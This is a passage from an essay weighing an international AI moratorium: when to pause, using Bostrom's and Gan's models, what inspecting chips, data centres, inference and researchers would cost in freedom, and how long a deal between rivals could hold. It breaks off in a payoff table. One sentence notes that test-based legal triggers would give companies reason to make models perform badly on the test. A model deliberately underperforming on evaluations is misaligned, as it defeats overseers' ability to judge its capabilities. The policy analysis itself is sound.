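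These results do not prove that governments should stop AI development today. Gan starts the clock when AI can fully automate programming, and the median forecasts of AI Futures Project members put that between 2027 and 2030. Safety research might become far more than three times as productive before then. But the results suggest that once AI begins to do most AI research, governments have little to gain from waiting longer.

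They might also recognise the milestone too late. The AI Futures Project warns that by the time people agree that AI has reached the automated coder milestone, it may have passed more dangerous ones. If a government took six months to recognise the milestone and another six to pass a law, only six months of the 18-month period would remain. In Gan's model, a pause that started more than about five months after the law passed would do more harm than good.

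A government also could not count on stopping just short of danger and staying there. Gloor argues that methods would keep improving even under perfect limits on compute, so the only way to gain much time is to slow down before the danger is obvious. He also doubts that AI will soon take over the hardest parts of alignment research, since it tends to speed up the easier tasks first. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that even if AI does take over the work, how much time the AI has to do it will still matter.

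### Political capital and badly aimed rules

A premature halt could make a later one harder to adopt. Bostrom worries that people would conclude the early halt was pointless and refuse another when it was needed. Even a failed call for a halt could discredit the people who made it if no catastrophe followed.

The 2023 open letter partly tests the second worry. No catastrophe followed it, yet the heads of several leading developers now want slower progress, so the letter evidently did not make the subject impossible to raise. It is not evidence about the first worry, because the halt it proposed never took effect. The AI Futures Project expects that a slowdown adopted by governments would instead make a stricter one easier, by setting a precedent and teaching officials how to run it.

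Opponents of an early halt sometimes predict that it would soon be repealed and sometimes that it would become permanent. Either could happen, but not both, so someone who thinks one is likely should give the other less weight.

Early rules may also regulate the wrong thing. Leicht's 2025 essay *A Moving Target* uses the European Union's AI Act as the example. Its drafters first concentrated on finished systems and how people used them. When general-purpose models became the centre of the industry, the drafters added obligations for those models, including pre-release duties and thresholds based on training compute. Developers then began to get better results by letting models compute for longer while answering, and to release improvements step by step. The thresholds and duties fitted this badly, so officials had to adjust them again through a code of practice. Leicht thinks California's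 SB-1047, a 2024 bill that also relied on compute thresholds, would have had the same trouble if it had become law.

Leicht did not think anyone knew enough in 2025 to write comprehensive AI regulation, and he feared that a poor attempt would waste political capital and leave misguided rules in place. A training cap is open to this criticism because it assumes that capability comes mainly from large training runs. A complete but temporary stop is less open to it. The AI Futures Project's simplest proposal would require companies to spend all their compute on serving outside customers, which would leave none for training, whatever method they used. Engineers could still find ways to run existing models more efficiently, and companies could store data for later training, so the rule would work better for months than for years.

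Leicht's essay also contains an argument against waiting. A plan to halt later needs a trigger, and he is sceptical of laws that take effect only when AI passes some test. Vague conditions would leave companies uncertain, and precise ones would give them a reason to make their models do badly on the test. Politicians would get little credit for a law that did nothing at first. Real-world damage is no better as a trigger, because after a sudden advance, it could become visible only when it was too late to act.

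*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) proposes that governments avoid heavy regulation for now and build their ability to regulate well if it becomes necessary. Supporters of early and late moratoria could agree on much of this preparation, but they would still disagree about what to do if the danger arrived before it was finished.

### What delay would mean for people alive today

About 62 million people die every year, and superintelligence might be able to cure most of what kills them. Bostrom therefore compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. His paper considers only the interests of people who already exist.

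He assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence succeeded, it would lower everyone's yearly risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it failed, everyone would die at once. If the only choice were to launch it now or never, launching would raise life expectancy as long as (1 − x)·1,400 > 40, where x is the chance of failure, which is true for any x below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, x would have to be below 33%.

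Bostrom then allows for waiting while safety research reduces the risk. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate today (1/40) and m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). The chance of failure is p₀ today and falls at a continuous rate r, so at time t it is p₀·e^(−rt). Expected remaining life is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t)·(1 − p₀·e^(−rt))/m₁.

The first term is the life people can expect before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until the launch, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and the years gained if it does. E(t) is highest when the chance of failure has fallen to

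(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

If the risk is already lower than this, it is best to launch immediately. If safety research cuts the risk by 10% a year, r is about 0.105 and the launch should wait until the risk falls to about 19%. If it halves the risk every year, the launch should wait until the risk falls to about 3.4%. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* list the resulting delays.

| Yearly reduction in risk | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
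|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays make sense only when the risk is high and safety research is making moderate or slow progress. If research is very fast, it soon removes most of the risk, and if it is very slow, waiting barely reduces the risk. For a risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, the best delay is 9.4 years. Valuing future years 3% less for each year of delay lengthens it to 11.3 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the delay shortens to 6.7 years, and adding a moderate dislike of gambling with one's life then raises it to 8.4.

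When Bostrom adds the safety windfall, the best pause usually comes after AGI exists and lasts from a few months to a few years. In several scenarios, speeding up development to reach that stage sooner is worthwhile. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He does not present this as a policy recommendation, and he lists many ways a real pause could go wrong.

The case for haste depends heavily on the life expectancy of 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years, the eight-month delay in the table would become almost 11 years under the same formula. The constant death rate also exaggerates the harm of a short delay. One death a year for every 40 people would mean about 200 million deaths a year worldwide, more than three times the number Bostrom gives. The real rate among people now alive is lower at first and rises as they age.

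In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that most people would never accept such gambles with everyone's life, however many years they might gain. He would want the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone built superintelligence. Bostrom allows for some risk aversion and notes that few people would stake their lives on a coin flip to double their remaining years. But calculating that a risk would benefit people doesn't entitle anyone to take it on their behalf.

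Economic losses are probably easier to bear. In one of Gan's policies, the company spends seven and a half months on safety research alone and then resumes development. If safety research is as productive as Gan's main scenario assumes, customers lose about 4% of the value of AI services over five years, but about half of it over the first two. The politicians who impose the pause would therefore face most of the complaints.

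A halt that left existing models running would do less damage. Reed reports an interviewee's argument that society could spend years learning to use today's models better, a reserve he calls a "product overhang". That may be true of office work, but Bostrom's point about ageing still stands unless today's models can cure ageing. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years and still wants to slow its development.

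### When future generations count

Bostrom leaves the question of future generations to later work, but in 2003 he found that even very long delays can be best for humanity if they reduce the risk of extinction. Humanity can still gain the benefits of superintelligence after a delay, as long as it survives the wait, even though people who die in the meantime never will.

If the aim is to give humanity the best chance of a long future, the timing formula favors a much longer delay. In that case, m₀ becomes the yearly chance that something other than AI destroys humanity, and m₁ becomes zero. If that chance is 0.1% a year and safety research cuts an initial 20% risk from AI by a tenth each year, the best delay grows from eight months to 29 years, and the risk at launch falls from 19% to about 0.9%. If the other dangers add up to 1% a year, the best delay is about eight years. These figures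 assume that safety research keeps up its pace for decades, an assumption absent from Bostrom's later scenarios.

Counting future people therefore favours much more caution, though it does not justify waiting for certainty. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), Binder similarly found that risks of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept larger risks. A company head or president who wants to live to see superintelligence may therefore prefer an earlier launch than future generations would.

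*The standard case for delaying AI* objects that the argument from the far future depends on a preference for the human species, because AI systems that replaced humans might also have lives worth living. This is a serious objection for anyone who cares only about the total amount of well-being, but it requires confidence that such systems would have experiences and that those experiences would be good. People who do not want humanity to die out can reject the objection without contradicting themselves.

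### Too early or too late

Since nobody knows the best date, governments also have to consider which mistake would be worse. Gloor thinks slowing down too late would be irrecoverable, and is much less sure that slowing down too early would do lasting harm. If dangerous AI is more than a decade away, an early limit on compute may be unnecessary and some developers may evade it, but those developers could not yet cause an existential catastrophe. If dangerous AI is close, a catastrophe could happen before a late limit takes effect.

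This favours acting now only if there is a real chance that the danger will arrive before governments would otherwise respond, and an early halt would reduce that risk. Safety research must also advance during the halt, or governments must use the time to prepare better controls.

The harm from an early halt must be small by comparison, but it can include irreversible harm, such as the deaths that occur during a delay. Those 62 million deaths are about 0.8% of the world's population. Even if superintelligence would have prevented all of them, a one-year halt would save more existing lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by more than 0.8 percentage points. A halt would not meet even this low standard if it came when researchers could learn nothing useful.

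Finally, an early halt must leave governments able to halt again. Suppose dangerous AI is certain to come, with a 30% chance that it arrives within two years, and a two-year halt at the right time would prevent a catastrophe. If governments can halt only once, acting now succeeds 30% of the time. Waiting succeeds in the other 70% of cases if they recognise the danger in time, so waiting is better if their chance of recognising it is above about 43%. If they can halt now and again later, acting now gives them both chances, and the only argument left for waiting is the harm done by the first halt.

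Gloor accepts one reason for a short delay. If a little more preparation would produce a much better rule, he would wait for it, because a careless rule could get in the way of later improvements.

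## Monitoring, surveillance and personal freedom

Even an early moratorium needs inspectors, and how much freedom people lose depends mainly on whom the inspectors watch. Rules for chip factories would affect hardly anyone, rules for home computers would affect nearly everyone, and controls on data centres, small groups of chips and researchers would fall in between. The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 contains all of these except controls on home computers, so it is a good test of whether an early halt can leave most personal freedom intact. The United States and China would govern the agreement through an executive council, and a technical body would coordinate inspections and set the detailed rules.

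### Chip makers

Inspectors would track every new AI chip from the factory until its owner installs it in a declared data centre. They would also monitor the firms that make memory for the chips and the firms that test, package and assemble the chips. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Sales of chips between member countries would normally go ahead, but sales of chip-making equipment would need the consent of both the United States and China. The council could also cap the number of AI chips made each year.

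Scher and colleagues think monitoring is feasible because the AI chip industry has so few firms. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors in them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of one essential machine. China, however, has a growing supply chain of its own. Inspectors would learn trade secrets but almost nothing about private individuals.

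People in countries outside the agreement might notice more, because members would need permission to sell those countries any advanced chip, even one not designed for AI. The draft's definition is broad enough to cover the processors in ordinary phones and laptops.

### Data centres and the people who use them

Any connected group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility. Owners could keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. Within 120 days each government would submit a register of these chips with their locations, types, quantities and serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval.

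The rules for training depend on how much compute it takes.

| Training compute | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, approved methods only |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Prohibited |

The technical body could make exceptions for uses it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars. It could also pause an approved training run if the model showed worrying abilities.

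To get approval for a run in the middle band, a developer would have to give inspectors access to all its training code and data, which might include medical or banking records. Inspectors would see the data only under supervision, the facility would log each access, and nobody could take storage devices or data away. These rules guard against leaks, but foreign officials could still see the records of patients who had never agreed to it.

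Monitoring how the chips are then used need not reveal much about anyone. The draft allows for resident inspectors, cameras, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. It also allows for rerunning some declared work to confirm that the owner described it honestly. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than inference does, so inspectors could limit the connections between chips to let a data centre answer users' questions but not train a large model. Nobody would have to read the questions to enforce this.

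That stops being enough once existing models can do AI research themselves, because inspectors then have to know what the models are working on. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests running automated classifiers on the content of all inference, including users' prompts and the models' answers. In 2025 Scher and colleagues had warned that controls on inference would be more invasive, but thought the models of that August were not obviously capable enough to need them. By September 2026, according to Amodei, AI was already drastically speeding up its own development. The main reason for not monitoring users' conversations may therefore have disappeared before any government has adopted an agreement.

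Companies already scan conversations for some dangers. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, recalls that OpenAI had banned the account of a person who later killed eight people in Canada. About a dozen employees had reportedly debated whether to alert the authorities, and the company decided against it. An agreement would need much more complete scanning. Scher thinks companies could easily add AI research to the uses they look for, but would find it very hard to prove to outside inspectors that their scans missed nothing.

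### Owners of small clusters

Scher and colleagues chose the limit of 16 H100s to spare hobbyists. Few individuals own close to that many. Under realistic but optimistic assumptions, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. Owners below the limit would not have to register, though governments would make "reasonable efforts" to notice anyone assembling a larger group.

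Owners above the limit might have to move their chips to a monitored building and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues do not think this is very burdensome, because cloud customers already work that way. The move would matter more to a hospital or law firm that keeps its own machines so that its records never leave the premises. In the United States, the government could take the hardware for public use under the Fifth Amendment if it paid fair compensation.

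Finding these owners is also harder than finding large data centres. Scher and colleagues expect that intelligence agencies could locate sites with 10,000 H100s or more, but are unsure about sites with 1,000 and think finding those with fewer than 100 may become quite difficult. Governments would have to rely on mandatory reporting, sales and financial records, police investigations and interviews with technicians. Investigators looking for unregistered chips will sometimes question people who have none, whereas an inspector who visits a registered data centre already knows who owns it.

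Scher and colleagues mention that the limit of 16 H100s might have to fall to 8. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could lower it immediately for 30 days, unless the United States or China vetoed the change. If better methods reduced the compute needed for a dangerous model by two-thirds each year, the limit would have to drop from 16 H100s to one in about two and a half years to keep the same protection. If they reduced it by 90% each year, this would take a little over a year.

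### Researchers

Scher and colleagues want to ban some research largely so that governments never have to watch billions of computer owners. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try. Their draft restricts a relatively small number of researchers instead.

The ban would cover methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for training outside monitored facilities, and better designs and manufacturing techniques for AI chips. Work on specific applications, such as diagnosing disease or discovering drugs, would stay legal. The technical body would class restricted research as either "controlled", which people could do under monitoring, or "prohibited". Governments would have to stop people from funding, hosting, teaching or publishing prohibited research, and punish those who carried it out.

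The number of people monitored would depend on whom officials decide to cover. The leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and perhaps only a few hundred people are critical to frontier development. Attendance at the main AI conferences is about 70,000, and tens of millions of people may have basic technical knowledge of AI. Under the draft, the United States and China could interview researchers who used to work in a banned field or now work in a field close to one, track their employment, and place auditors in selected organisations.

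Chip inspections cannot replace this attention to people. Scher cites a study of the methods behind two well-known models, which found that researchers had developed about half of the methods with fewer than 8 H100s, which is within the private limit. The large-scale tests that often follow are easier to notice.

Scher lists 28 ways to enforce a research ban or to become more confident that others are keeping it. Some would apply only to organisations that declare themselves, such as current AI developers. These organisations might have to register research plans, submit papers before publication, run monitoring software on work computers, and let an AI system check their code. In a stricter version, staff would work in secure rooms without personal devices. Methods for finding secret projects reach further into private life, and include intercepting communications, interviewing researchers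 and people close to them, searching homes and computers, using lie detectors, and running sting operations.

Scher proposes safeguards for several of these methods. Automated code review could report only violations and refer cases to a human when necessary, so inspectors would not read a company's secrets. A researcher's own government could sit in on interviews, and an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve searches. Whistleblowers would get anonymity, protection from retaliation and asylum for their families.

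The protections are weakest when an agency is looking for undeclared projects, because it has to examine many people before it knows whom to suspect, and a judge can do little to limit that stage. Scher warns that governments could misuse badly protected methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and that some of the 28 methods may turn out to be undesirable. He also thinks a credible criminal ban would by itself reduce work on frontier AI to perhaps 1–10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. If he is right, governments could leave out the most invasive methods and still prevent most of the research.

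### Scientific speech and nuclear secrets

A ban on publishing and teaching restricts speech, and American law on nuclear weapons offers some precedents. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making these weapons is secret by default, even if a private person works it out without seeing government documents. Lawyers call such information "born secret". In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. It then dropped the case as moot, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the rule violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

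Other laws cover more than nuclear weapons. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets agencies forbid inventors to disclose or even use an invention with military implications, and agencies have issued hundreds of these orders on cryptography. Until 1996 the United States also controlled exports of cryptographic techniques as if they were weapons. The same techniques now protect online shopping and banking, so officials who treat a general tool as a military one can hold back important civilian uses.

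The precedents show that the United States has restricted ideas before, but not that its courts would accept a ban on AI research. A treaty would not solve this, because American courts do not let treaties override the Constitution. The ban would also be harder to keep narrow. Few people outside the military need to know how to build a hydrogen bomb, but a cheaper way to train AI could help a hospital as much as a company pursuing superintelligence. Researchers with ideas near the boundary of the ban would have to ask an official before discussing them, and some would choose a clearly permitted subject instead.

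### Everyone with a computer

The draft does not cover ordinary computers. AI 2040 also exempts them, at least at first. It recommends a course that the AI Futures Project calls Plan A, under which governments would register and inspect chip factories, large buyers and data centres. Either the United States or China would eventually be able to halt the chips.

Alexander defends these rules against the charge that they would create a surveillance state. He compares them to American rules for addictive medicines, which require factories and pharmacies to register and pass inspections. He expects the chip industry to move from about the 50th to the 95th percentile among American industries for burdensome regulation, while most people notice nothing. These are rough guesses. Alexander's own estimate was a move from the 40th to the 75th, and a chip expert he consulted estimated the 20th to the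 95th. The comparison is fair for factories and data centres but less reassuring for individuals, because pharmacies also enter each patient's purchases in a state database, and Alexander says that patients often miss prescriptions when something goes wrong.

There are good reasons to think nobody would need a licence for a laptop. An H100 AI chip costs about $40,000, so cheaper devices do not contain one. Linking many weaker machines works badly, and the largest successful training run spread across different places reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world.

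According to the plan, consumer hardware would become a problem if production approached twice its current level, which would happen in the mid-2030s at present growth rates. Governments might then put ordinary chips under a cap-and-trade system, which would raise their price, or require manufacturers to redesign them so that they could not train AI. The redesign worries people who believe they should decide what their own machines do. Some hobbyists run old server hardware at home because it becomes affordable after a few years, and they fear that controls meant for data centres will still apply to it then.

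They also point out that AI and computer graphics both rely on multiplying large grids of numbers, so it is hard to make a chip that handles games well but cannot train AI at all. Alexander's supporters reply that AI chips are specialised enough for a regulator to recognise, and that a legal limit can be somewhat arbitrary and still work. That is true while the difference in performance between AI and gaming chips is large. But manufacturers would have a strong incentive to design chips just below the limit, and each time they succeeded, regulators would be tempted to widen the definition.

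Plan A would also end the release of new open-weight models after 2030, which Alexander accepts as a loss of freedom. Nobody would search computers for existing models. People could use newer models only through a company's servers, where someone else can record what they ask.

### How nuclear inspection compares

Nuclear facilities are closely monitored, yet almost nobody outside the industry feels watched as a result. Supporters of controls often point to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. It monitors over 700 declared facilities, with more than 1,400 cameras and some 23,000 seals. American regulators go further and station two resident inspectors at each of the country's commercial nuclear power plants.

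*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 of the agency's tools and looks for an AI equivalent of each. The agency compares what governments declare with what its inspectors find and with public information, so it can use one source to find errors in another. A nuclear facility submits an itemised list of its material, and a data centre could similarly submit a confidential list of its hardware. Krawec rates this as hard to achieve for now, because no central authority can demand such a list. The easiest tool to copy would be a database of public information, which can be built without anyone's permission. It might include research papers, patents, shipping records and social media posts, so even a tool that requires no access to buildings can gather information about individuals.

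The comparison with uranium works best for counting chips. It works less well for checking how people use them, because a data centre may process the private conversations of millions of people, whereas uranium contains no information about anyone. Ordinary people also own computers whose chips differ from AI chips mainly in degree, but they have no use for enriched uranium.

In a 2026 forum dispute over how far the nuclear model could apply to AI, one participant argued that governments could prevent dangerous AI for a very long time without measures drastically more invasive than nuclear inspection. AI chips costing more than $1,000 would run only "signed" code, programs that carry a digital mark of approval. Phones and game consoles already work this way, and few people mind.

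An opponent replied that such a rule would restrict far more people than just reactor operators, and that no law requires anyone to buy a phone with these limits when unrestricted computers are also on sale. The opponent did concede that the rule might be no more invasive than nuclear controls if ordinary processors stayed unrestricted and only a few chip makers had to comply.

The price threshold and the terms of approval matter more than the signature. A rule for chips costing $40,000 or more would mostly affect businesses, while a $1,000 threshold could include powerful gaming graphics cards. An authority that approved everything except large training runs would be a nuisance, but one that had to approve each program could also refuse secure messaging software.

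Another participant pointed out that nuclear controls leave most basic science alone. People may develop and publish new kinds of laser, although a better laser might one day make it cheaper to enrich uranium for weapons. Authorities step in when somebody tries to build the enrichment system. The supporter of signed code wanted a similar line for AI, where related computer science would remain free but officials would intervene when someone published a much more efficient training method. This would be narrower than a general ban on AI research, but it would still forbid papers that any computer science department would now be proud of.

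### When cheap technology creates pressure for surveillance

Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* explains why a destructive technology could lead to mass surveillance even if nobody wanted to be watched. He compares inventions to balls drawn from an urn. Most have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Nuclear weapons are hard to make. If physics had allowed anyone to make one from household materials, some of the world's billions of people would have used them to destroy cities, and the threat of punishment would not have stopped them all.

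A society in that position could try to suppress the technology, change what people want, or stop every attempt before it succeeded. Stopping every attempt would mean watching everyone. Bostrom imagines a "freedom tag" that people must wear around their necks. It sends video and sound to computers, which alert human officers to suspicious activity. He does not recommend building this system now and recognises that it could help a tyranny take hold.

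The argument applies to AI if training a catastrophically dangerous model ever becomes as cheap as buying a personal computer. Governments would then face the same pressure to watch everyone, whether or not they had adopted a moratorium. This is the best reply supporters of an early halt have to objections about personal freedom, because they want to prevent such training from becoming that cheap.

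A 2023 forum essay opposing an indefinite pause argued that halting AI for more than a few decades would probably require a worldwide police state. It argued that chips and methods would keep improving during a pause, and that human-level AI might eventually need only about 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which already cost roughly $1 million. Even if an international ban on computer hardware made it ten times as expensive to produce, a decade of progress could cancel the increase. Many of the better methods come from small experiments, and the essay said that stopping these would mean policing what people now regard as free speech. It also said that people who cheated would gain enormously. The author was uncertain about the conclusion, and would accept even a police state if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent.

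In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor raise a related objection to non-proliferation, their term for policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI. They expect enforcement to become increasingly draconian because the knowledge needed to build such AI is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. They also think that relying on a few approved developers would make society fragile, since a flaw in one model could affect everything built on it. They prefer to make society more resilient, but Scher and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, may be cheap to carry out and too hard to defend against.

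Both objections assume that chips and algorithms keep improving during the halt. In the 2026 dispute, the supporter of signed code replied that governments could stop improving them long before a laptop could train a superintelligence. The supporter thought drastic surveillance might not be needed for more than a century, and was about 85% confident that cutting off large industrial investment would be enough. A critic thought small clusters, such as those film studios use for animation, might be able to train better models than today's within 10 to 15 years.

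The disagreement is mainly about how much researchers can achieve with little money and few chips. If frontier progress needs industrial budgets, inspectors can concentrate on companies for a long time. If a few people with ordinary hardware can find a much better approach, a lightly monitored moratorium will fail, and governments will have to choose between abandoning it and watching many more people.

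### Who controls the inspectors

Governments could also abuse monitoring powers adopted for good reasons. A register of chips or a list of AI researchers would be useful to a government that wanted to punish critics or favour friendly companies. Scher and colleagues recommend narrow powers, international control and public reporting. They also argue that the alternative is worse, because the first people to build a superintelligence that obeyed them might gain unrivalled power, and there could be as few as one to ten of them. This argument is strong if superintelligence is near, but weaker if it is decades away, because people would then be accepting an immediate risk of abuse to avoid a distant one.

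*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a 2026 critique of Plan A, makes the liberty objection in more detail. Under the plan, governments would have physical access to most AI computation in a readable form. The critique compares this to giving officials access to every file on a person's computer, since by then people would use AI to run businesses, design products and plan election campaigns.

Plan A promises that some consumer services will not store what users write, but it would limit the services with a full guarantee to the computing power of 100,000 H100s worldwide. The equivalent of another 100 million H100s would have a partial guarantee, and up to 100 billion would have none. If the world used all of this capacity, about a millionth of it would carry the full guarantee. The critic adds that the plan has elaborate measures to keep both countries in the agreement but nothing comparable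 to make them respect privacy.

One of the plan's authors at the AI Futures Project replied that surveillance would be more dangerous under most alternatives, because fewer companies and countries would have frontier AI and the public would see less of how they used it. The author also said that the plan would still work with a much larger share of private services and without the ban on open-weight models. If so, supporters could drop these limits on freedom. Another commenter doubted that this would help, because governments strong enough to carry out the plan would have every reason to keep the monitoring and leave out the privacy.

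Alexander points out that people already tolerate a lot of surveillance. Banks know what their customers buy, and in January 2026 the Trump administration introduced rules requiring makers of certain chips to check their customers and their customers' customers. His critics answer that they object to much of this too. Existing surveillance is evidence that inspecting chip owners would be a small change, but it cannot justify reading everyone's conversations with AI.

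Better hardware could reduce how much inspectors need to see. Timing the signals between a chip and servers around the world could confirm roughly where the chip is. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also describes a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and compares the chip's memory with the work its owner declared. Inspectors would learn whether the declaration was true without seeing the data.

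Most of this technology is not ready. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version of the secure processor in less than two years and then add it to existing chips, but they thought most verification methods needed years of research. A year later, Scher and colleagues still expected it to take two to five years to develop chip security good enough to resist a capable government that feared being caught. Until then, inspectors would need physical access to data centres. An early moratorium would therefore begin with more intrusive inspections than a later one might need, which is an exception to the rule that waiting makes controls harsher.

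The same hardware can also give governments more power. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that location reports could make export controls easier for honest owners, who could prove that they had not passed their chips on, and that similar mechanisms could limit how many chips work together. The draft agreement allows for remote switches that turn chips off. Such a switch protects privacy better than an inspector reading data, but whoever controls it could shut down the computers of a hospital or an opposition party.

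### Fears of a permanent ban

Surveillance is easier to accept if it will end, but the draft agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once researchers have solved alignment problems reliably for years, experts agree that the methods work, and a carefully monitored international project is ready to continue. But the council can change the agreement only if all its members consent, so either the United States or China could keep the restrictions in place even after those conditions were met. A country could leave with a year's notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large groups of chips.

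The 2023 forum essay put the chance of a very long AI ban with no fixed end at between 10% and 50%. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Germany suspended some of its nuclear power for three months, which became part of a permanent exit. In the United States, nuclear capacity has hardly grown since 1990, although building new plants is legal. AI might follow the same course, since nobody knows how to prove an advanced system is safe, and fear of a sudden jump in capability could make governments reluctant to end a pause. The essay acknowledged that some pauses did not become permanent, including the one on recombinant DNA.

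Someone who thinks AI will remain dangerous for decades may consider a ban of that length a success, but the monitoring does not have to last as long as the ban. Legislatures could give surveillance powers their own expiry dates, so that officials would have to justify them again every few years. This would not satisfy people who object to the ban itself, but agencies would find it harder to keep powers they no longer needed.

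### Where controls on firms become controls on the public

| Control | People it reaches at first | What would extend it to the public |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking new AI chips | A few manufacturers and their customers | Ordinary phones and computers become useful for training dangerous AI |
| Inspecting data centres | Operators and large AI companies | Inspectors need to know what users ask |
| Limits on small clusters | Some companies, universities and wealthy hobbyists | The limit falls to hardware that individuals can afford |
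| Research bans | Thousands or tens of thousands of specialists | Officials restrict teaching and publication in wider areas of computing |
| Rules for personal computers | Nearly everyone | Already public |

If an early moratorium only had to prevent large training runs, it could rely on controls on chip makers and on the physical operation of data centres, and these controls burden a few firms. Controls start to burden the public when the dangerous activity no longer needs a large training run. That could happen because an existing model can do dangerous research on request, or because an affordable computer can train a dangerous model.

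AI companies already use their models to do research, so an agreement adopted now might have to include checks on what people ask AI systems. An automated check that revealed only violations would be much less harmful than letting officials read conversations. Personal computers are probably still some years from being able to train dangerous models. A research ban could delay that further, but it would restrict scientists' speech as soon as it took effect.

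## How long an agreement between rivals could hold

A country that stops developing AI while its rival carries on will eventually lose its lead. If both stop, each has to worry that the other is secretly continuing. How long an agreement can last therefore depends on how quickly a cheater could get ahead and how much each side will spend to catch one. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this problem mathematically. In its main example, an agreement can last about a year and a half, but that figure depends on several numbers chosen for illustration.

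### How long one country could stop alone

The American lead over China in AI is short. Lennart Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* cites an Epoch AI estimate that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the lead at four to eight months. It also estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because much of China's progress comes from training on the outputs of American models and using methods that Americans discovered. During a halt, China would have less and less left to copy.

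Gan turns this into a formula. Let G be the gap in capability when the leader halts. Each month the follower's own research closes a fixed amount of the gap, a, and copying closes a fixed share, δ, of whatever gap remains. (Gan calls the copying "diffusion".) The follower catches up after

T* = (1/δ)·ln(1 + δG/a) months.

If the gap is 100 points, a is 3.4 points and δ is 13.2%, the follower is gaining 16.6 points a month when the halt begins. At that rate it would catch up in six months, which is the lead in the ordinary sense. But its gains shrink as the gap closes, to 10 points a month when 50 points remain and little more than 3.4 near the end. By the formula, catching up takes 12 months, twice the lead.

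Gan took the 12 months as an input from the AI Futures Project's estimate and chose the model's other numbers to fit. In the full version, where the follower's research speeds up over time, this fit implies that diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress at first, a share nobody has measured. A follower that kept pace entirely through its own research would catch up in six months.

In Gan's simulation, a race between the two countries has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. If the leader pauses for 12 months and does safety research, the chance falls to 29%, but a longer pause would let the follower overtake. A reduction this large depends on the strong assumption that the first country to build AI better than top human experts can end the danger from the other country's programme. If both programmes run to completion, the pause lowers the risk only from 99% to 94%.

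A leader could also slow down without stopping. In the model, it stays ahead as long as it spends about 0.9% of its compute on making AI more capable, but the danger depends heavily on how it slows down. A monthly limit on risk reduces the danger from the leader's own AI from 75% to 65% but raises the danger from both countries together from 80% to 97%, because it slows the leader late, when its models are most dangerous, and the follower then catches up with dangerous models of its own. Keeping capability research at 5% of compute throughout, with 25% for safety research, lowers the combined danger to 41%. This counts against the AI Futures Project's preference for slowing down late, at least while China is racing.

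The AI Futures Project still thinks the United States should slow down alone if it has to. Chinese companies would then have weaker American models to copy. American companies also cannot yet keep a foreign government from stealing their best models, so racing ahead might soon give China the same capabilities. But the project expects a slowdown by one country to gain a year or so at most, whereas an international agreement could gain years or even decades.

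### When two countries would both stop

In Gan's game, two countries each choose whether to pause AI development or advance it. Survival is worth 1 to each country. Strategic control is worth another 4, which they split equally unless only one advances, in which case that country takes it all. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

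- If both pause, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5.
- A country that advances in secret and meets no response gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.
- If both race, each gets 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0.
- A country that keeps waiting while its rival advances gets 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6.

| Leader's payoff, follower's payoff | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
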